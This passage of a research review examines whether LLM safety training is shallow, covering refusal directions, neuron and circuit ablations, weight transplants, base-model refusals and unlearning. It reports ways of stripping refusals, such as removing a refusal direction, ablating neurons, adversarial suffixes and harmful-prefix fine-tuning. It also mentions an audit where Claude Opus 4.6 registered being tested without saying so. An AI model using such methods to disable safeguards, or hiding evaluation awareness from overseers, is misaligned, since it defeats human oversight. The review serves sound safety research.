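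Some of that improvement could have come simply from more safety training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a control for this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They trained one copy of the same Llama model on plain refusals and another on recoveries, using the same requests. When the answer already contained fifty tokens of harmful text, the first copy continued harmfully in 80.4% of cases and the second in 9.0%, so the lower rate in this test came from the recoveries themselves. The comparison does not show why the recovery-trained model also held up better under fine-tuning.

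Adversarial fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time. Qi and colleagues could not train a model this way from scratch because Llama's original safety data are not public, and they suggest that adding the recoveries afterwards was a poor substitute. The experiment does not show how durable safety would be in a model trained on recoveries throughout.

### Why the training signal fades

Qi and colleagues suggested informally that the effect of safety training is shallow because a model that always opens with a refusal seldom writes harmful text during training, so it receives almost no correction for what it would do in the middle of a harmful answer. Young (2026) turned this kind of reasoning into a proof in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*

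The proof assumes a scoring rule that gives each finished answer a harm between 0 and 1. Let *h*(*t*) be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first *t* tokens. The score function at position *t* is the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token likelier. Young proves that

gradient of expected harm = Σ E[Cov(*h*(*t*), score function at *t*)],

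where the sum runs over positions. The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position *t*, and E averages over the text that might precede them. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, *h*(*t*) does not vary, the covariance is zero, and training has no reason to prefer one token to another.

For example, suppose a model gives three-token answers (the numbers here are invented). The first token is "Sorry" or "Sure", each with probability 0.5. After "Sorry", the answer is always harmless (harm 0). After "Sure", the second token is "first" with probability 0.9, which makes the answer harmful (harm 1), or "but" with probability 0.1, which makes it harmless. The third token is a comma or a colon and doesn't affect harm.

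Suppose each choice between two tokens has its own adjustable number, the log-odds. The covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in expected harm between the tokens, where *p* is the probability of the riskier one.

- At position 1, expected harm is 0.9 after "Sure" and 0 after "Sorry", so the signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225.
- At position 2, the choice matters only after "Sure", which occurs half the time, so the signal is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.045.
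- At position 3, both tokens lead to the same harm, so the signal is 0.

The training signal is strongest at the first token. Suppose that by the time training has lowered the probability of "Sure" to 0.02, it has barely changed the second choice. The signal at position 2 is then 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0018, a twenty-fifth of its original value. The model looks safe because its expected harm is 1.8%, but if something else puts "Sure" at the start of the answer, the chance of harm is still 90%.

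Young calls the last position that can affect harm the "harm horizon." The signal is exactly zero after it, as at position 3. Where the choice of token still affects harm slightly, the signal is weak, and its size is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that the position accounts for.

The proof covers training that uses the model's own answers and minimises expected harm plus a penalty for diverging from the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits this description if the scoring rule stays fixed. The proof does not cover methods that act on activations, multi-turn conversations, or objectives that reward recovery at later positions. Young proposes an objective that rewards such recovery and shows that it does create a signal past the horizon, which gives recovery training a theoretical basis.

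Young's paper groups DPO with the methods it explains, but its proof does not directly apply to DPO or supervised fine-tuning. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers and supervised fine-tuning from fixed examples, so both can train the model on text that it would rarely write. Lyu and colleagues offer a separate theorem for these two methods. If the base model already predicts the later tokens of a refusal with probability above 1 − ε, it has little left to learn from them, and the gradient of those probabilities is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). The theorem needs ε to be close to zero. In their measurements the probabilities were around 0.5, where √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound gives no reduction. The theorem also requires a lower cap on the learning rate as the number of training steps grows, which partly guarantees that later positions change little. The theorem describes a plausible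 tendency but is far from showing that these methods must produce shallow safety.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides evidence that safety training can change more than the first words of an answer. In three models, training with DPO in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens compared with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. DPO may be able to affect tokens this late because the unsafe answers in its training pairs contain later tokens for the model to learn from.

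Young's theorem also does not establish that safety training is shallow in practice. It applies to that claim only if early tokens determine whether an answer is harmful, and Young reports no experiments showing that they do. If a scorer counted an answer as harmful only when it contained a complete and accurate procedure, the horizon might be near the end. Bach and colleagues argue instead that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence everything after them. This explanation does not involve harm, so it would better fit the decline on benign requests.

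### What later tests found

Training models to recover from a harmful start has so far moved the weakness later in the answer without eliminating it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models trained this way on harmful answers much longer than those in training. The models refused less often as the harmful text grew longer, though still far more often than models without the extra training. The researchers checked for stock refusal phrases in the next fifty tokens, so they would have missed a model that changed course without using one. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that learning to recover from a bad start transferred poorly to failures later in an answer. They concluded that extending safety deeper into an answer is an incomplete goal on its own.

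These results suggest that the models learned something closer to recovering within this range than to a general disposition to stop causing harm. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of both Qi papers, similarly concedes in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

### Depth in the output and depth in the network

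The divergence curve shows where in an answer the behaviour changes, but not which parts of the network produce the change. A model uses all of its layers to compute every token, including the first. Safety training could change only the first token's probabilities by altering weights in every layer, or change a whole answer by altering weights in a few. Young also notes that because all positions share the same weights, training on the opening shifts later probabilities too, possibly in ways unrelated to harm.

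Zhang and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of depth differ, because the network still had the means to refuse at positions where its ordinary output showed no sign of it. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn deep into harmful answers, at points where models no longer refused to continue, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the marker. The probe separated harmful from benign conversations with over 99.5% accuracy on validation data. A probe could reach that score by recognising the topic, but inserting the marker also made most well-aligned models refuse again. Work on refusal as a direction in activations more directly examines these means of refusal.

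The curve measures only what later training added to the base model, so it can miss safety learned in pretraining. If the base model already declined harmful requests and later training changed little, the divergence would be low at every position, and a reader could mistake inherited safety for no safety. This is a practical concern for models trained for safety from the start, and benign fine-tuning tests them better than the curve does. High divergence far into an answer does not prove intrinsic safety either, since Qi and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning a finished chat model with 256 safety examples.

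## Refusal as a direction in a model's activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of finished chat models for what makes them refuse. They studied 13 open models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

A language model keeps a running state for every token, a list of often several thousand numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the difference between two points has a direction. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the states for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, then used separate instructions to pick the difference that best controlled refusal while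 changing little else.

### Removing the direction and adding it

The researchers first removed the direction from the model's states. If *x* is a state and *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*.

The product *r* · *x* measures how far the state *x* points along *r*. Subtracting (*r* · *x*)*r* from *x* gives *x*′, which has no component along *r* but is unchanged in every direction at right angles to it. In a made-up two-dimensional example, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), then *r* · *x* = 2 and *x*′ = (0.8, −0.6). Removing the direction in this way tests whether it is necessary for refusal.

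To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added it to the models' activations on harmless instructions, and refusals appeared. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This test also helps rule out crude damage to the models as the explanation for the first result, since damage would be unlikely to produce a fluent refusal.

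Both tests worked across the 13 models. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the attack success rate depended on whether the model also received its default system prompt, the written instructions that come before a conversation:

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
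| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 results weaken the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B gave very few harmful answers even without the direction, so it can probably refuse without it. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that its wording alone does not explain the difference between the model families.

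General ability barely declined. On tests of broad knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, scores for the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of these models. The test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, subjects on which a chat model often comes close to refusing.

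For these models, the result refutes the claim that removing refusals must also reduce capability. Modifying a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. But the experiment started with finished chat models, so it cannot show where the refusal direction came from or when the models acquired it.

### From one direction to a thin layer

Even if one direction controls refusal, safety need not be superficial, because that direction can turn on or off a computation that is spread widely through the network.

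A single direction can also control a behaviour learned in pretraining, such as which language a model answers in. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, added one direction to the states of Qwen3-4B and switched its answers from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, though this kind of switching worked in just 3 of the 19 models tested. The direction only selects an ability that exists elsewhere in the model, since Chinese vocabulary and grammar must involve a great many weights. Finding a single direction for refusal is therefore weak evidence that refusal was added after pretraining.

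Activation along the refusal direction also depends on other parts of the network. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful part of the instruction. When the researchers added an adversarial suffix, a string of text appended to a request to defeat refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead, and activation along the refusal direction weakened. The analysis covered only one suffix and one model, but it suggests that the direction reflects how earlier parts of the network processed the request.

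### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions instead of computing them from averages. They searched for a direction that stops refusals when removed, causes them when added, and leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained one lowered it only to 56.7. Nearly half of the original drop therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction. A drop in ability after a single ablation is poor evidence that the ability shares structures with refusal.

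The same work found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone with basis directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ contains every sum

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. The training aims for a cone in which every direction passes both tests, so that removing any one of them is enough to stop refusals. Backups would behave differently, because refusals would continue until all of them were gone. A cone makes refusal more complicated than a single direction does, but no harder to remove.

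Two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected by interventions on one another. They found several and concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some were refusals of harmful requests, and others were of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, which ranged from moral disapproval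 to a terse statement of confusion.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing:

| Source of the removed direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Refusals to help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

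The mixed direction removed most of Gemma's refusals, but someone who tried only the first direction might have called them robust. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while refusal rates for the other kinds remained at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the test.

Their explanation is that all 11 directions share a small core of features, with a longer tail of features for particular styles and subjects. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect on refusal, which supports the idea of a core.

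### Recognising harm without refusing

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness signal appeared at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusals while the harmfulness signal remained.

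Arditi and colleagues found that their adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction. They noted that this disagreed with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, which had found that such suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if refusal and harmfulness are separate signals.

The "refusal direction" may not represent refusal. Harmful and harmless instructions differ both in how dangerous they are and in whether the model refuses them, so subtracting their average activations mixes the two differences. Arditi and colleagues accept that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which uses the same kind of direction as a measuring tool in two 8-billion-parameter models, compares prompts that a model refused with prompts that it did not. This isolates refusal better, but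 the refused prompts are usually also more harmful. A better comparison would include harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

The ability to recognise harm could easily come from pretraining, since ordinary text contains much information about what people consider dangerous. Post-training might then mainly connect this recognition to refusal, or strengthen a connection that base models already have. In that case, part of the safety mechanism would be intrinsic by origin. This would give little reassurance to a developer releasing the weights, because a model that recognises a dangerous request can still fulfil it.

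### Sparse weights and fifty neurons

Researchers have also found that changing a small part of a model's weights can weaken its safety. According to Arditi and colleagues' summary, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this while preserving the models' usefulness by removing a small group of safety-critical neurons and ranks (simple components of a weight matrix). Liu and colleagues describe a similar result for Llama-2, in which disabling one attention head raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% while changing 0.006% of the parameters. Like the refusal direction, these results count against dependence. However, the rest of the network might still contribute to safety by acting through these few weights.

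A 2026 result shows how easily readers can conclude too much from this kind of ablation. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, announced that 50 of the 350,208 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B control its "safety refusal template". Lee and colleagues studied the same kind of neuron in GPT-2. Removing the 50 neurons changed the format of the response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. Unit 42 concluded that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable.

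A change of format is not the same as a harmful answer, and Unit 42's announcement gives no count of harmful answers. The research paper behind it, by Liu and colleagues, does:

- In 296 cases (57%), a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal and unethical, followed by a discussion of legal consequences.
- In 96 cases (18%), the response became unclear, with some hedged engagement.
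- In 3 cases (0.6%), the model complied, each time with a disclaimer.

By this count, harmful content barely rose. But if all 96 unclear responses had contained harmful material, the rate would have been 19%, so grading them separately would give a better measure of harm.

A smaller test in the same paper looks far worse, with 12 of 14 previously refused prompts "flipped" to compliance after the same kind of ablation. The answers in that test were only 60 tokens long, and the two tests may have counted different things as compliance. Taken alone, the smaller test would suggest that ablation had removed almost all of the model's safety, while the larger one suggests that it had mainly changed the model's wording.

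The controls support the narrower claim that these 50 neurons influence how an answer opens. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure". Removing the 50 neurons reduced this preference by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. However, the chosen neurons don't control safety in general. On 17 prompts about suicide, removing them changed 7 responses from unclear to an outright refusal.

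Liu and colleagues also argue that the warnings come from pretraining and are robust. The warnings survived the removal of 500 neurons, but removing 1,000 flipped the result on all 14 prompts in the smaller test. Surviving an ablation is also evidence only that the warnings are robust, not that they come from pretraining. Checking whether the base model produces the same warnings would be a better test of their origin.

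They did compare the base and chat versions of a related model, Qwen2.5-7B. All the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention parts of the network, and none involved the 50 neurons their method had identified. The model may therefore have learned during post-training to use neurons that already existed. Smaller changes could still matter, as they did in GPT-2. Even so, the comparison shows that training need not install a behaviour in the same place where researchers can switch it off.

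### When an ablation does nothing

A failed ablation doesn't show that a model's safety is deep, because the intervention may have been wrong for that network. In Gemma-2-9B, Liu and colleagues found that removing the neurons their method picked out had no effect on the preference for refusal, however many they removed. Joad and colleagues stopped 81.1% of refusals in the same model with their mixed direction, so the neuron ablation failed because it was the wrong intervention, not because refusal runs through the whole model. Liu and colleagues think that Gemma's neurons do carry a safety signal in earlier layers, but that attention cancels it before the model chooses its first word.

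An ablation can also fail because other parts of the network compensate for the loss. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until researchers suppress the refusal features that normally act before them. If researchers removed only the earlier features, the model might still refuse, and those features would look irrelevant. Factual knowledge seems to behave similarly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

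Compensation makes a safeguard harder to remove, but post-training could have produced the backup as easily as pretraining. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the rest of the network again after the ablation and then removing whatever became active. They also need a positive control, an ablation known to work on the same model, because without one a null result may only mean that the tool was too weak.

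Developers can fine-tune a model to discuss a request and explain why it is declining, instead of giving a stock apology. Such models can keep refusing after someone removes the refusal direction, probably because the refusal no longer depends so heavily on one signal near the start of the answer. Because this resistance comes from a final round of fine-tuning, continued refusal is weak evidence that a model's safety is intrinsic in origin. It is better evidence that the safety persists, but only against this kind of ablation.

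### How far complete accounts have come

With a complete account of a model's mechanisms, researchers could trace how the model gets from a request to a refusal and see which other routes exist, instead of guessing about gates and backups. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Even the first step is difficult, because a single neuron or attention head often seems to respond to several unrelated things, so removing it may disturb more than the behaviour under study.

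Nobody has such an account of a large chat model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. That has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

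Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that individual neurons are easier to describe and predict than the field had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further with the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, someone would still have to work out how those neurons combine to produce a refusal, and whether other neurons would take over if these failed.

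Anthropic's team has had more success translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. Lindsey reports that such tools now support some of Anthropic's monitoring but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations. If a description mentions harm, researchers would therefore still need an ablation to show that the model's refusal depends on what the description identifies.

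## Refusal in models that had no safety training

Arditi and colleagues studied only finished chat models. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They formatted each request as a conversation and had the model write the assistant's reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

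On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. The gap between 48% and 3% suggests that the base models were reacting to something in the harmful requests rather than refusing at random.

The rates depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful, polite AI assistant. Many of Pythia's refusals were "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. These count as refusals, although they may have little to do with harm.

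Kissane and colleagues also computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of instructions. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, removing the direction stopped nearly all refusals. Adding a direction from either the base or the chat model raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%. Chat training probably strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. In LLaMA 1, however, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing.

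### Assistant transcripts in the pretraining data

It is hard to show that these refusals are intrinsic in origin in recent base models. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both pretrained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their web data could have included its refusals. A base model that learned to refuse from such transcripts would have acquired the behavior indirectly from another company's safety training.

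Developers also shape the pretraining text. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Some developers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predate ChatGPT, so a base model can refuse without having trained on ChatGPT transcripts. One reader suggested a simpler source for the refusals, which is that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions. Another thought that a base model would refuse less often if the prompt called it a "henchman" instead of an "assistant", which researchers could test by changing that one word.

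But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of the newer base models often sounded like a chat model's. The transcripts may explain both the polished refusals and the single direction that controls them. The difference could also be due to LLaMA 1 being less capable, and Kissane and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Editing the training data would be a more direct test. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning in Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. The base model solved far more problems when its answer opened with "Okay", a word that also opened most of the worked reasoning in its later pretraining data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in 10 billion tokens of that data and retrained the model from an intermediate checkpoint. When answers opened with "Chicken",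 the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

"Okay" kept its effect, probably because the model had learned the association earlier in pretraining. A model could also learn to refuse that early, so deleting assistant transcripts from only the last stage of pretraining might leave refusals intact.

Wang and colleagues varied the opening of the base model's answers but did not edit the data for refusals. Starting with "I'm sorry" led the model to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and moved its activations closer to those for refusal text in the training data. When answers to unsafe requests started with "Okay" after a paragraph break, 0.2% were harmful, compared with 42.4% when they started with "Okay" and a comma on the same line. A base model's refusals can thus depend on the first few tokens as much as a chat model's do.

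### A search for refusal circuits

In October 2026, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, went looking for the neurons behind such refusals. They worked with the feed-forward parts of the network and treated each row of a weight matrix there as a neuron, which gives about a million neurons in Llama-3-8B. Each neuron received an on-off switch, and the full set of switches is called a mask. The search left the weights alone and adjusted the mask to minimise

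α × (error on refusals, using only the selected neurons) + β × (error on harmful answers, using only the other neurons) + λ × (share of neurons selected).

The error is high when the model gives the example text a low probability. The first term favours a selection that refuses on its own, the second favours a remainder that complies, and the third favours a small selection. Yu and colleagues set α and β to 1 and λ to 0.05. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They left attention intact throughout and stopped after 50 updates.

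The selected neurons, which the paper calls a refusal circuit, made up less than 1% of each model. On harmful prompts from a different collection, BeaverTails, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues then removed each circuit and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each weight matrix.

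| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

They conclude that weak refusal circuits already exist in base models. The Mistral results can't support this, because the ablation used the instruction-tuned model. The Qwen results are also weaker than they look, because random damage alone raised the attack success rate by 31 points, more than half of the 56-point rise from removing the circuit. The control used only one random mask per model, so there is no way to tell whether 31 points is typical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones.

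### Finding a circuit or building one

The search optimised for the scores of 100% and 0%. Testing on new prompts shows that the result generalises, but every prompt in both the search and this test was harmful, so a circuit that answered everything with an apology would also score 100%. Running the isolated circuit on harmless prompts could rule this out, but Yu and colleagues report no such test.

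A search over masks can also create a behaviour that the network never had. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took an image-recognition network with random weights and only chose which weights to keep. The surviving part matched a smaller network that had been trained in the ordinary way. Their intuition was that if a given subnetwork performs the task with probability *q*, and there are *S* subnetworks, the probability that none of them does is about

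(1 − *q*)^*S*.

If *q* is one in a billion and *S* is ten billion, the probability that no subnetwork works is about 0.005%. The formula wrongly assumes that the subnetworks are independent, but it shows why having many to choose from matters. The search picked 10,376 of Llama-3-8B's million neurons, and the number of ways to do that has roughly 25,000 digits.

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that a transformer layer with random weights also contains subnetworks that can translate between languages. With pretrained word embeddings, these subnetworks reached 98% of a small trained model's score on one test.

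A base model is a much better starting point for such a search than random weights because it can already write a refusal, as Qi and colleagues showed by supplying the opening words. The search may only need to switch off whatever makes other responses more likely than an apology. Learning a mask from 100 refusals may therefore amount to a small amount of safety training. Fifty updates leave little room to construct complex behavior, but they may be enough to produce a model that refuses everything.

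The control for this objection is to run the same search on a network known to lack the behaviour. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this for grammar in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, using the language model BERT. Their search found subnetworks that labelled parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy. When they randomly reset the layers above the word embeddings, the search still reached 87.5%, so most of the first score was little evidence of what those layers had learned. For parsing sentences, the score fell from 86.9 to 54.3 after the reset, which is much better evidence that the layers had learned something in training.

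A fully random model would be too weak a control for refusal, because it probably couldn't produce a fluent sentence after so short a search. A better control is a base model pretrained on the same text with refusals and assistant transcripts removed. If the search also made that model refuse every harmful request, the search would be creating the behaviour rather than finding it. An easier control would be to search the original base model for something it never does, such as answering harmful requests with a cake recipe. Yu and colleagues report neither control, and no published study appears to have run one for refusal, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings in general need such controls.

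Yu and colleagues do have some evidence that the neurons in their circuit matter more for refusal than others. They gave the models ordinary safety training but let it change only the circuit, or only a random set of neurons of the same size. Averaged over four runs, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random neurons. The comparison favored the circuit, because the search that found it and this training drew refusals from the same dataset. The untrained model's rate was about 50%, so changing a random 1% of the neurons was enough to produce most of the improvement.

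The best evidence that base models already refuse is still the count of their refusals, which requires no search. The directions found by Kissane and colleagues are the next best evidence, because averaging over 32 pairs of instructions is far less likely than setting a million switches to produce a behaviour the model didn't already have.

### Circuits that differ from search to search

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on one checkpoint of Llama, they got different circuits. The average overlap was 0.26, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their neurons. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so the searches found many more of the same neurons than chance would explain.

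Yu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly, but their ablations are hard to reconcile with this. If several circuits could each produce refusals independently, removing one should leave the others working, yet the refusal rate fell to almost zero. Perhaps refusal depends on the neurons the circuits share, which researchers could test by removing only those. Or perhaps each search assembled its own circuit from parts that serve other functions in the intact model.

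A network that certainly has a behaviour often contains more than one circuit that can produce it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Low overlap between circuits therefore doesn't refute the claim that refusal was already there, but it would be wrong to call any one of them "the" refusal mechanism.

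It also complicates the account of how refusal changes during safety training. Yu and colleagues followed a circuit across checkpoints and found overlaps of 0.78 to 0.98 between neighbouring checkpoints. But they started each search from the previous circuit, and searches started from scratch on a single checkpoint agree much less, so some of the apparent continuity must come from the starting point.

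### Moving weights between models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, an August study, avoided learned masks. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one safety-trained and one not, and copied either all the attention weights or all the feed-forward weights from the first into the second. The prompts were harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 after each transplant:

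| Pair and test set | Feed-forward weights | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 17 | 2 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 27 | 10 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 21 | 5 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 17 | 0 |

On a larger set of 100 prompts, the RealSafe feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights produced 8. The feed-forward weights also carried over 33 of 100 mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

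A transplant can show that a set of weight changes is enough to make a model refuse requests it used to answer, whereas an ablation tests whether a part is necessary for refusal. Because the two models are otherwise identical, a transplant also isolates what training added. The transplanted changes still depend on the rest of the recipient model to have an effect, so a successful transplant does not show that they contain the whole mechanism.

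The comparison favours the feed-forward weights because they outnumber the attention weights about four to one in the Llama pair, and Zong and colleagues had no control matched for size. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest changes between a base and a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B in the attention weights. The two studies used different models, and the largest weight changes need not be the ones that matter most for refusal.

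Zong and colleagues transplanted the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, adding at each step the block that produced the most refusals. All six searches selected layers 8 to 11 first, though in the Llama pair those layers alone produced at most 2 refusals out of 30. The blocks' effects were not additive. On TwinPrompt, transplanting six of the seven RealSafe blocks produced 24 refusals, while transplanting all seven produced 19.

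Neither pair is a clean comparison between a base model and the same model after safety training. The recipient in the RealSafe pair is a distilled model, which DeepSeek had already trained on a larger model's answers. The donor in the Llama pair descends from Meta's instruction-tuned version, so its weights also include that training. The experiment used only prompts that the recipient had answered, so it leaves out every refusal that the recipient already gave. Repeating it with a pretrained-only recipient and an unfiltered set of prompts would show how much safety training adds to the refusals a base model starts with.

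## Dangerous knowledge removed after training

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, so that the model can't reveal it even if its refusals fail. The developer adds this kind of safety after training, so it would not be intrinsic in origin, but it would persist if the knowledge were really gone.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Most research on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

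The questions are a proxy because publishing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy. Li and colleagues add that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

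The same paper introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes the model on hazardous text, called the forget set, and on harmless text, called the retain set, to minimise

loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over the retain set.

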